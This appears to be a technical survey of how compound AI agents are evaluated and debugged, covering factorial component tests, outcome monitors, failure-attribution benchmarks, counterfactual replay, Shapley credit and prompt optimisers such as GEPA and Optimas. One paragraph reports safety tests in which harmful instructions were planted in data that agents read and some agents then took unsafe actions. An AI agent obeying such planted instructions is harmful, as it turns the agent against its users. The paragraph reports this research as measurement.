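Many replacements change two things at once. Suppose a developer replaces the check on the sales agent's totals. The new check may differ both in its rule for when to warn the model and in the response the model gets with a warning. The old response might be one sentence of caution, while the new one also lists ways to recompute the total.

Zhang and Chang write $\mu(d, r)$ for the average task result with rule $d$ and response $r$, using 0 for old and 1 for new. They split the gain from changing both as follows:

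$$\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0) = \underbrace{\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_1)}_{\text{rule effect}} + \underbrace{\mu(d_0, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0)}_{\text{response effect}}$$

Take these made-up success rates:

| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 40% | 50% |
| New rule | 42% | 60% |

The package gains 20 points. The formula changes the response first, which adds 10 points, and then the rule, which adds the other 10. If the rule changes first, it adds only 2 points and the response adds 18. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the rule adds 8 more points with the new response than with the old one, which is the interaction effect from the earlier formula. If that effect were zero, the order wouldn't matter.

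A developer who tests only the old and new packages knows the total of 20 but can't divide it among the parts. Of the 33 full-task comparisons in the review, 15 changed a whole package like this. Such a comparison is enough to decide whether to adopt the package, but not which part to improve next.

The split is also useless if the old agent had no warnings. The response then makes no difference under the old rule, so the formula attributes the entire gain to the new rule, even if any warning at any moment would have helped as much. To measure a rule's value, researchers have to compare it with another rule that also produces warnings.

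### Outcome Monitors

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) made that comparison. Its monitor learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a tool result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. In tests of four models on 80 workflows with injected faults, completed runs rose from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%).

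They then ran 57 other workflows on two models to find out which part of the package helped. When they warned the agents at every step but removed the list of tools from the note, the agents completed 30 of 114 runs. With the list restored, the agents completed 43, a gain of 11.4 percentage points with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 20.2.

The timing of the warnings seemed to matter much less. In another test, the researchers gave every warning the same general wording and list of tools, then moved the warnings to other positions in the run. Agents completed 33 runs with the monitor's timing and 32 with the altered timing, a difference of 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). A small benefit from the monitor's timing is still possible, and the researchers calculate that a test of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The altered warnings also went to the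 same workflows as the original ones, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor is good at choosing which runs need a warning.

Subtracting the list's 11.4-point gain from the package's 17.2-point gain would not show how much the monitor's rule adds, because the two gains come from different workflows and the list's gain comes from an agent that received a warning at every step.

The value of a warning also depends on how often the agent would have failed without it. If $f$ is the failure rate without warnings, $a$ the share of failing runs that warnings rescue and $b$ the share of successful runs that they spoil, then success changes by

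$$f a - (1 - f) b$$

In the main test, 285 of the 320 runs failed without the monitor. With it, 62 of those succeeded, but 7 of the 35 successful runs failed. So $f = 0.89$, $a = 0.22$ and $b = 0.20$, which gives the gain of 17.2 points. With the same $a$ and $b$, warnings would lower the success rate of an agent that failed less than about 48% of the time without them. But $a$ and $b$ would probably differ for such an agent, and seven runs are too few to estimate $b$ precisely. On workflows without faults, the monitor turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

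Even measuring task completion missed some errors. In a test with faults modelled on real incidents, corrupted values spread in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still counted as complete.

### When every component check passes

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed reports of 150 incidents in working AI systems. In their most striking case, the F1 score of a system that used a model to answer questions from retrieved documents fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for 11 days, during which every component check passed.

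The cause was a rebuilt search index. Such an index stores each document as a list of numbers called an embedding, and many systems scale embeddings to the same vector length. The rebuild changed the scaling, which shifted the similarity scores, so the model received irrelevant documents.

For example, suppose the system ranks documents by multiplying matching numbers in the query and the document and adding the results. A query of (1, 0) gives 0.8 for a relevant document at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 for a less relevant one at (0.6, 0.8). If the rebuild stores the second document at three times its length, as (1.8, 2.4), that document scores 1.8 and ranks first, though the search still runs quickly and without errors.

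Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components, not within them. The case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the checks they describe tracked response times and error rates, which measure whether a component is running, not the quality of its output. A daily test of the search on 100 questions with known relevant documents would probably have caught the change within a day. Their five categories of failure also include retrieval, generation and tool failures, which sound at least partly like failures within components.

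The incidents come from open-source projects and anonymised companies, and outsiders can't check the company cases. Like the GitHub collections of agent faults, the incidents also leave out failures that nobody noticed, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. The search index case is believable because its mechanism makes sense, and one such case is enough to show that a system can get much worse while its component checks still pass.

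The figures for remedies need more caution. According to *Compound AI System Reliability*, systems with at least three safeguards, such as checks on output quality, recovered 71% faster on average than those with unstructured monitoring. The presentation of the work describes comparing matched groups of incidents and deliberately introducing faults into a six-component system. Teams that install three safeguards may also have better engineers and more people on call, and the matching would have to account for that.

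### Testing combinations of components

Measuring how components interact requires replacing more than one at a time. A full factorial test runs every combination, so $k$ components that can each be on or off need $2^k$ versions of the agent. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools, and Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components. Eight components would need 256 versions, or 76,800 runs if each version runs 100 tasks three times.

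The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the budget covers 1,920 runs and there are five components to test. Testing the plain agent and five versions with one component each allows 320 runs per version, so each comparison is between 320 runs and 320. Spreading the same runs over all 32 combinations of the components leaves only 60 for each, but every component is on in half of them. Its average effect can therefore be estimated more precisely, by comparing 960 runs with 960. Scoring each combination reliably would take many more runs. The average can also mislead if a component helps in most combinations but not in the one the developer plans to use.

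A fractional factorial test runs a carefully chosen part of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one on a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. They had four components: document retrieval (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file (S), a validator that it can call while working (X) and a memory of useful terms (M). Instead of all 16 versions, they ran the eight with an even number of components:

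| Version | Score | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | X + M | 0.921 |
| R + M | 0.885 | R + X | 0.893 |
| S + M | 0.919 | S + X | 0.917 |
| R + S | 0.857 | All four | 0.885 |

Each component is on in four versions and off in four. The versions with retrieval averaged 0.880 and those without it averaged 0.917, so retrieval lowered the average score by 0.037. The other three components each changed it by about 0.011 or less.

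The saving has a price. Write +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off. In all eight versions, $M = R \times S \times X$. Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives

$$X \times M = R \times S \times X^2 = R \times S$$

because $X^2$ is always 1. The columns for the two pairs are identical, so the test can't separate the interaction of R and S from that of X and M. Applying the interaction formula to the averages in the table gives −0.02 for both pairs. The real effect could belong to either pair or be split between them, or it could be noise.

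Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations leaves more effects that can't be told apart. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a floor-wax experiment that tested five ingredients in eight runs instead of 32. That design can't separate the effect of the catalyst from the interaction of two of the emulsifiers. Researchers who tested an agent with the same design could credit memory with a gain that came from two other components working together.

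Fractional tests assume that a few single effects and small combinations explain most of the result, which ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls the sparsity of effects principle. Liu's results broadly support the principle for agents, since single effects explained most of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues' data also fit, since adding up their single effects predicts a score of 0.923 for S + X + M, a version outside the eight, and they measured 0.911, a difference within the noise.

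All of those scores come from tasks on which the plain agent scored 0.910. On harder tasks, the plain agent scored 0.720 and S + X + M scored 0.783, so an easy test set can hide most of what the components contribute. If testing a fraction of the versions this way shows a large joint effect, the developer can run the eight missing versions to find which pair causes it.

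## Finding which step caused a failure

Tests over many tasks show which components help an agent on average, but a developer looking at one wrong chart needs to know which step of that run went wrong. Researchers call identifying that step "failure attribution."

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed the usual definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run, replace the mistake at step $t$ with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the rest of the run follow. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Several mistakes may qualify, so the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

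$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose the sales agent filters orders by shipping date instead of order date at step 3, adds them up at step 4 and reports the total at step 5. Correcting the filter gives the right total, so step 3 is decisive. Typing in the right number at step 5 would also correct the answer, but the agent made no mistake at that step because it reported what the program had printed.

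The definition is imprecise about what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", but a real agent that continues from a corrected step may well make another mistake. The difference matters a lot if the original run had two mistakes but hardly at all if it had only one.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work on a question together. A program assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, each of which has at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs can exceed 100 steps.

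Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The experts worked from the logs, so their labels are judgments about what a correction would have done.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps. Given the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It did best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking a step at random would have been right 11.6% of the time on average.

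### What later methods achieve

Newer models do better on the same runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 read each log in one go and found the decisive step in 46.8% of the short Who&When runs and 27.6% of the Magentic-One runs. It found the decisive step in only 17.4% of coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps. Long runs are difficult partly because they contain many mistakes that didn't cause the failure. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, and the agents had later repaired 62% of those that weren't decisive.

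Finding the step that caused a failure also depends on what the log records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that records what each model call received as well as what it returned. Their best method that only read the logs found the right step 30.3% of the time with the full record and about 17% with outputs alone. This makes sense for failures at hand-offs, because if the log shows the model's code but not the five-row preview it was working from, a reader can't tell whether the model ignored a refunded order or never saw one.

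TraceElephant also includes environments for rerunning the agent to test guesses about which step caused the failure. Rerunning raised accuracy to 33.3%, a gain of about six runs out of 220.

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the step to find differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is responsible for catching an error and misses it, they blame that component. If a reviewer at step 6 in the shipping-date example was supposed to check the date column, the step to find is still step 3 under Who&When's definition but step 6 under TraceElephant's. Accuracy figures from the two benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different skills.

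Strong models also do poorly on long runs from realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The best score was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Human annotators agreed fairly well about the same runs, so ambiguous labels probably explain only part of the low scores. A small model with 4 billion parameters beat all six after it was trained on the human labels.

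Published scores can look much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, takes a recorded run, replays it up to some step and injects one error there. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested three trained methods on these runs and on the natural failures in TraceElephant in November 2026:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
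|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |

A planted error is usually the only serious mistake in its run, while a natural failure may contain seven or eight. The methods also had 6,257 planted failures to learn from, compared with 218 natural ones. RecordRoute ranks steps by their words and fragments of words, so it may also be detecting the style of injected text rather than the error itself. A developer debugging an ordinary failure should expect results closer to those in the right-hand column. *BLADE* (2026) reports a higher average of 57.6% over five sets of runs, but those sets mix natural and injected failures, and a single prompt scored 52.0% on them.

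Even on natural failures, a method can score well because the labels follow a pattern. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies customer-service agents that often fail by giving up early. By convention, the label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On three of the paper's five sets of runs, always naming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time, better than any other method tried.

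They also used replay to check whether each of 596 failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 did (11.1%), though the share ranged from zero to 87.4% with other agents and tasks. The test is strict, because an agent that totals the wrong rows could still reach the right answer by going back to the file and starting again. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the same run can have a decisive step.

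The best published methods do better on Who&When than the best rule based only on position. Naagarajan and Streif report that the methods reached 52% on the short runs and 28% on the long ones, compared with 16% and 12% for the rule.

### What a finished transcript can't show

These methods can all be graded against labels, but most labels come from people reading transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who only reads a completed transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that coincided with the failure.

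Suppose the sales agent prints a table at step 4, and pandas shows only ten of its 300 rows. At step 7 the agent reports a total that is too low. The shortened table may have caused the error. Or the program may have computed the total from all 300 rows, and the total is too low because the grouping step dropped orders with no shop name. To find out, a developer can go back to step 4, show the model the full table, and see whether the total changes.

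Counting labels over many transcripts doesn't show which step caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at safety tests with harmful instructions planted in the data that agents read. The instructions had arrived in a reply from an online service in 84.9% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered them that way. The first figure therefore doesn't show that agents are too trusting of such replies. After adjusting for the type of task, the researchers couldn't tell whether the delivery route made any difference.

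Pakhomov and Nijkamp's argument doesn't show that labels from transcripts are usually wrong. If the code filters on `ship_date` and the user asked for orders placed this year, a careful reader can in effect run the experiment by recomputing the total using the order date, and be quite sure of the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept an untested label if it comes from a method that others have validated against real interventions.

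### Counterfactual replay, step by step

In counterfactual replay, a program restores a run to an earlier step, changes that step and runs the agent on to see whether the outcome changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The rest is mechanical:

1. A program repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
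2. It carries out the replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. The same agent continues without help until it finishes. The program repeats this five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
4. The program goes back to the same step, carries out the agent's original action and lets the agent continue another five times.
5. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

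With $Y_j$ equal to 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, and with $a'$ as the replacement for the original action $a_t$, the score is

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

The replays of the unchanged step serve as a placebo. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations. Without the placebo for comparison, a useless diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

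In one run, an agent had to work out a customer's compensation for late deliveries and send an email about it. The run took 44 steps and failed because the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models chose to replace the email at step 43. Seven of their replacements led to five successes out of five, compared with one out of five for the original email, a score of +80 points. Claude Fable 5.1 chose to look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of the unchanged ones did, so its change scored −60. With five continuations on each side, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

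Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and most of the Claude models might have scored higher with more reasoning. Always choosing the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1, so this shortcut, which does very well on some labelled runs, lowers scores when the correction has to work.

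The failures came from small models in one simulated shop. The researchers kept only runs that failed repeatedly, which makes the scores cleaner but leaves out occasional failures.

### Replaying without a known correction

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) can test a step even when the developer doesn't know what the correct action would have been. It has the agent decide again at that step and continue, many times. If the failure rate drops, the outcome depended on something from that step onward. Developers can also use it to force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Replacing a tool's result is the most useful of these for hand-offs, because developers can use it to run the experiment with the full table.

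Restarting a run from step $k$ also redoes every later decision. Suppose the agent chooses between two revenue columns at step 4 and gets it wrong half the time. Restarting from any of steps 1 to 4 fixes about half of the failed runs, even though nothing was wrong with the first three steps, while restarting from step 5 fixes none. Shah therefore takes the latest step at which a restart still has a statistically clear effect, here step 4, and calls it the point of commitment.

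This method probably works poorly for mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the model always drops the blank rows when it groups by region, letting it decide again will produce the same code, and no step will seem to matter. The developer then has to supply a different action. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step.

### Restoring a run exactly

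A replay is reliable only if it restores all the state that affects the result, and some of that state is easy to miss. For example, a notebook might set a random seed, draw 1,000 orders at step 2 and draw another 1,000 at step 6. If a replay from step 6 reloads every variable but restarts the random number generator from the seed, step 6 will draw the same orders as step 2. The analysis would then differ from the original, even though every table matched before step 6 ran.

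Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this kind of error in 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so only the environment could vary. The restored copies were identical to the saved states byte for byte, but runs continued from them differed from the original run for nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the position in the random number sequence removed every difference.

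Comparing copies with each other would have missed the problem. Five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all restarted the random numbers from the same wrong place. The final grades never changed either, since the program kept retrying until its tool calls worked. An agent that responds to a failed call by trying something else might well get a different result.

Whether a replay matches the original run also depends on what the researcher compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised this to 68. But most of the mismatches were in text about when a login would expire. When printed text was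 ignored, 66 replays matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

Ignoring the text is reasonable for a fixed program, but the text may affect what a model does next. Matching tables aren't always enough either. In one pair of replays, Liu and Lu found the same outputs, database rows and test results, but the next password reset request stored different data in each.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. Developers can still compare success rates over many continuations, as ReplayRCA does, but five continuations on each side of the comparison will reveal only large effects.

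### Two mistakes and no decisive step

Suppose a company's orders come to $1,000 and its order file stores amounts in cents. At step 3, the sales agent joins the orders to a customer table in which one customer appears twice, so $400 of orders are counted twice. At step 6, it prints the total with a dollar sign but doesn't convert the cents to dollars. pandas behaved as documented, the interpreter ran the code, and the model reported the printed total. If the components' contracts require no more than this, the run is a composition failure.

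| Mistakes corrected | Reported total | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $140,000 | 0 |
| Join only | $100,000 | 0 |
| Unit only | $1,400 | 0 |
| Both | $1,000 | 1 |

A set of fixes is worth 1 if it produces the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Neither fix produces the right answer alone, so the run has no decisive step.

This assumes that the agent repeats its other mistake. If everything after the corrected join became correct, as in Zhang and colleagues' wording, the unit would also be right and step 3 would be decisive. A real agent might repeat the mistake only some of the time. If it converted the cents in two of five continuations, correcting the join would succeed 40% of the time.

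The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit among the fixes. Apply them one at a time in some order, note how much each one adds when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders. For $n$ fixes in a set $N$, with $v(S)$ as the worth of a subset $S$, fix $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

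With two fixes there are only two orders. If the join comes first, it adds $0 - 0 = 0$. If it comes after the unit, it adds $1 - 0 = 1$. So

$$\phi_{\text{join}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by the same calculation the unit gets one half.

One half is the join's share of the gain from fixing both mistakes. It doesn't mean that there is a 50% chance the join caused the failure, or that fixing the join would make the agent right half of the time, since fixing the join alone achieves nothing here.

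Each fix can also get the same value in the opposite situation, where either one is enough. Suppose the only problem is the duplicated customer, and the agent could either remove the duplicate before the join or remove the repeated orders afterwards. The worths are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, and each fix again gets one half. A developer who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether to make one change or both. The four worths show which, as an interaction effect does for averages over many tasks.

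Shah tested a case in which fixing either of two steps was enough to prevent the failure. Testing one step at a time can give each step the full blame, so the total is about twice what it should be. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The values add up to 0.91 with rounding, less than 1 because steps that the agent decides again can go wrong again. In the cents example, testing one fix at a time wrongly blames neither step.

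As with combinations of components, the cost doubles with each addition. Five continuations for each subset of fixes would take 20 runs for two fixes, 5,120 for ten and over 5 million for twenty. Shah's tool samples random orders instead. With 100 orders of twenty fixes and five continuations after each fix, that is still about 10,000 runs. In the cents example, each random order would give the join either 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the estimate from 100 orders would have a standard error of

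$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05$$

and would usually land between 0.40 and 0.60. It is much cheaper to read the run first, pick out two or three suspicious steps and test every combination of those.

Nobody seems to know how many real failures need two fixes. For five of ReplayRCA's 62 failures, no model found a single action that repaired the run. Some of these five may contain independent mistakes, or the models may have missed a repair that existed. Rahman and colleagues mention runs that fail without any single decisive mistake, but leave them out of their analysis of first mistakes.

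### Where to repair a run

One could object to searching for the step where an error began, because a developer wants the agent to work and the best place to intervene may be elsewhere. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would work, and so would correcting the refund. If the failure is labeled with a single step, only one of these answers counts as correct, but replaying the run with each fix would show that both work.

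The objection seems right for rescuing a particular run, because a late repair leaves the agent fewer chances to go wrong again. In ReplayRCA, the 117 diagnoses pointing to the final step succeeded 90% of the time, but most were easy cases in which one last action was missing.

But a successful repair can be weak evidence of the cause. If any replacement were allowed, a diagnosing model could always replace the final answer with the right number, and every failure would appear to come from the last step. ReplayRCA allows only a single tool call and removes most free text, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent instructions. A similar test for data analysis would need its own limit, such as allowing changes to one filter or one join but not to the reported answer.

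To prevent the next failure, a developer needs to know where the error started and where a check would catch it. Wang and colleagues, in their study of 95 failed runs, distinguish the origin of a failure, the earliest error that led to it, from the decisive step, which can come later. In the duplicated customer example, the origin is the join, but the most useful change might be a rule in the harness that compares row counts after every join. No step of the failed run contained that rule, so a developer could not find it by replaying the steps one by one.

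Prevention also depends less on correctly attributing the failure in any single run. Zhang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's answers over the Magentic-One runs. The most frequent answer was the same agent for all three ways of reading the logs, and the experts had also blamed that agent most often. The attributions were poor for individual runs, but together they identified the component that most needed work.

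## Optimising the components together

Once developers know where an agent tends to fail, they usually edit a prompt or a check by hand and rerun the tests. An optimiser automates this by proposing changes to several parts of the agent, running the agent on sample tasks and keeping the changes that raise the end-to-end score.

### The optimisation problem

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem for an agent $\Phi$ made of modules. Each module is a call to a language model, with a prompt and a set of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Let $\Pi$ be all the prompts and $\Theta$ all the weights. For a task $x$ with scoring information $m$, such as the right answer, a measure $\mu$ gives the agent's output a score from 0 to 1. The goal is

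$$\max_{\Pi,\,\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\bigl[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\bigr] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

A rollout is one scored run of the whole agent on one task, and $B$ is the number the developer can afford.

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight affects the final error. This only works if every step between the weights and the error is smooth. Running Python code isn't smooth, because the code can call `sum` or `mean` but nothing in between. Matplotlib returns an image but no information about how different code would have improved it. An optimiser therefore has to try a change, run the agent and check the result.

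Each try costs money. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested several optimisers, and the agent's own model calls cost between $2 and $167 per search. Testing every combination is even less practical here than with components that are simply on or off, because choosing one of ten models for each of four modules already gives $10^4$ combinations.

### What an optimiser can change

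*Adaptive-GEPA* (2026) distinguishes prompt optimisation, which edits prompts inside a fixed program, from full-program optimisation, which can also change the modules, control flow, tool use and model settings. Both leave the weights alone. In the sales agent, the parts differ in how far an optimiser can reach into them:

| Part | What an optimiser can change |
|---|---|
| Language model | Prompt, settings, choice of model, and weights if the developer has access to them |
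| Tool descriptions | Wording, argument names, examples |
| Harness code | Length of the preview, checks, retries, order of steps |
| Interpreter | Only what goes in and what the harness does with the output |
| Plotting library | Only the arguments, or a function wrapped around it |

A developer could edit pandas or seaborn, but would then have to maintain a private copy. It is easier to wrap the libraries in a new function. The harness could give the model `plot_totals`, which groups with `dropna=False` and draws sums. The libraries would be unchanged, but the two defaults that spoiled the revenue example would no longer affect the chart.

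### DSPy and textual gradients

DSPy, released in 2023, made this kind of optimisation practical for many developers. The developer writes the agent as a program with named modules, and an optimiser fills in the prompts. MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, searches over instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose what to try next.

TextGrad, from 2024, applies the idea of a gradient to prompts. A language model criticises the final output, the criticism is passed backwards through the modules, and a model uses it to revise each prompt. These "textual gradients" are written suggestions, and following one may not reduce the error.

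It is often unclear which component a criticism applies to. If the totals leave out orders with no region, a complaint about the chart may lead to a longer plotting prompt, even though the plotting component never received those orders. To address this, *TextResNet* (2026) splits the feedback into what a component should have done and what went wrong in earlier components. The model that rewrites the component's prompt then ignores the second part.

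DSPy and TextGrad have had mixed results. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DSPy raised a question-answering system's score from 33.8 to 44.9, while TextGrad lowered it from 33.8 to 24.9. DSPy also lowered a product recommender's score from 21.2 to 18.2.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites prompts and leaves everything else fixed. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the agent, and works like this:

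1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a comparison set, and score the original agent on the comparison set.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a few feedback tasks. Record what the module received and returned, the score, and any text the scoring produced, such as an error message.
4. Show this record and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
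5. Run the same few tasks again. If the score improves, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the comparison set.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

Step 4 gets more information from each run than a score alone would give. A score of 0 can have many causes, but the message `KeyError: 'region'` shows the model that the code used a column that doesn't exist.

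The "Pareto" part is how GEPA picks a candidate in step 2. Always picking the one with the best average tends to get stuck, because the search keeps refining one approach. GEPA instead keeps candidates that do best on at least one task. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Missing values | Dates | Joins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
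| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

C has a better average than B, but GEPA never picks C because A is at least as good as C on every task. A leads on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. B's prompt may contain advice about joins that a later candidate can build on.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering multi-step questions, maths, instruction following and privacy. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, reached 48.9. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA used 3,936 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA on competition maths, by 38.0 to 32.0.

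On four of the benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points when it picked candidates with the Pareto method, but only 6.1 when it always refined the best candidate. Merging the best module prompts from two candidates raised the score by another 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it by 2.5 with Qwen3 8B, so prompts that work well in separate candidates don't always work well together.

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) examined how much of GEPA's gain depends on reading traces by comparing it with a simpler search. The simpler search shows a model a few random examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt on validation tasks and keeps the best one found. With GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.14 on the six benchmarks, but the simpler search used 55% fewer rollouts.

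The exact tie was partly luck. GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and by 4.7 on one maths benchmark, while the simple search led on three others. Chen also gave the simple search a much larger budget on one benchmark after a first attempt did badly. With the first attempt's score, the simple search would average 59.6, and its gain over the original prompts would still be about 86% of GEPA's.

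GEPA's lead on HotpotQA is probably the most relevant result for data analysis, because an error in data analysis can start in any of several steps and a trace helps to find which one. But Chen's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Optimas

Optimas tries to ensure monotonicity, meaning that the agent does not get worse when a component's local score rises. It learns each component's local score from the agent's final results instead of using one that a developer wrote.

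Let $r_k(x_k, y_k)$ be the learned local reward when component $k$ receives $x_k$ and returns $y_k$, and let $R$ be the end-to-end score. The local reward is aligned if, for any two outputs $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$ from the same input,

$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^-]$$

In other words, an output should get a higher local reward only if the rest of the agent does at least as well with it. The training goes as follows:

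1. Run the agent as far as component $k$, and have the component produce two different outputs.
2. Run the rest of the agent several times from each output and average the final scores.
3. Label the output with the higher average $y_k^+$ and the other $y_k^-$.
4. Train a small language model to give $y_k^+$ the higher reward, by reducing the loss

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

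The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the better output's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

In the sales agent, the totals step might produce two alternative tables, one with a row for the blank region and one without. A check that the code ran would give both the same score. But if the final answers based on the first table are right more often, Optimas learns to score that table higher.

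Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it against its local reward, using a method that suits the component, such as ranking candidate prompts, training weights, or sampling different models and settings. It accepts a change only if the whole agent also improves on a small validation set. After each change, it collects some new pairs and updates the local rewards, since an output that worked well for the old plotting step may work poorly for the new one.

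| System | Original agent | Best other optimiser | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
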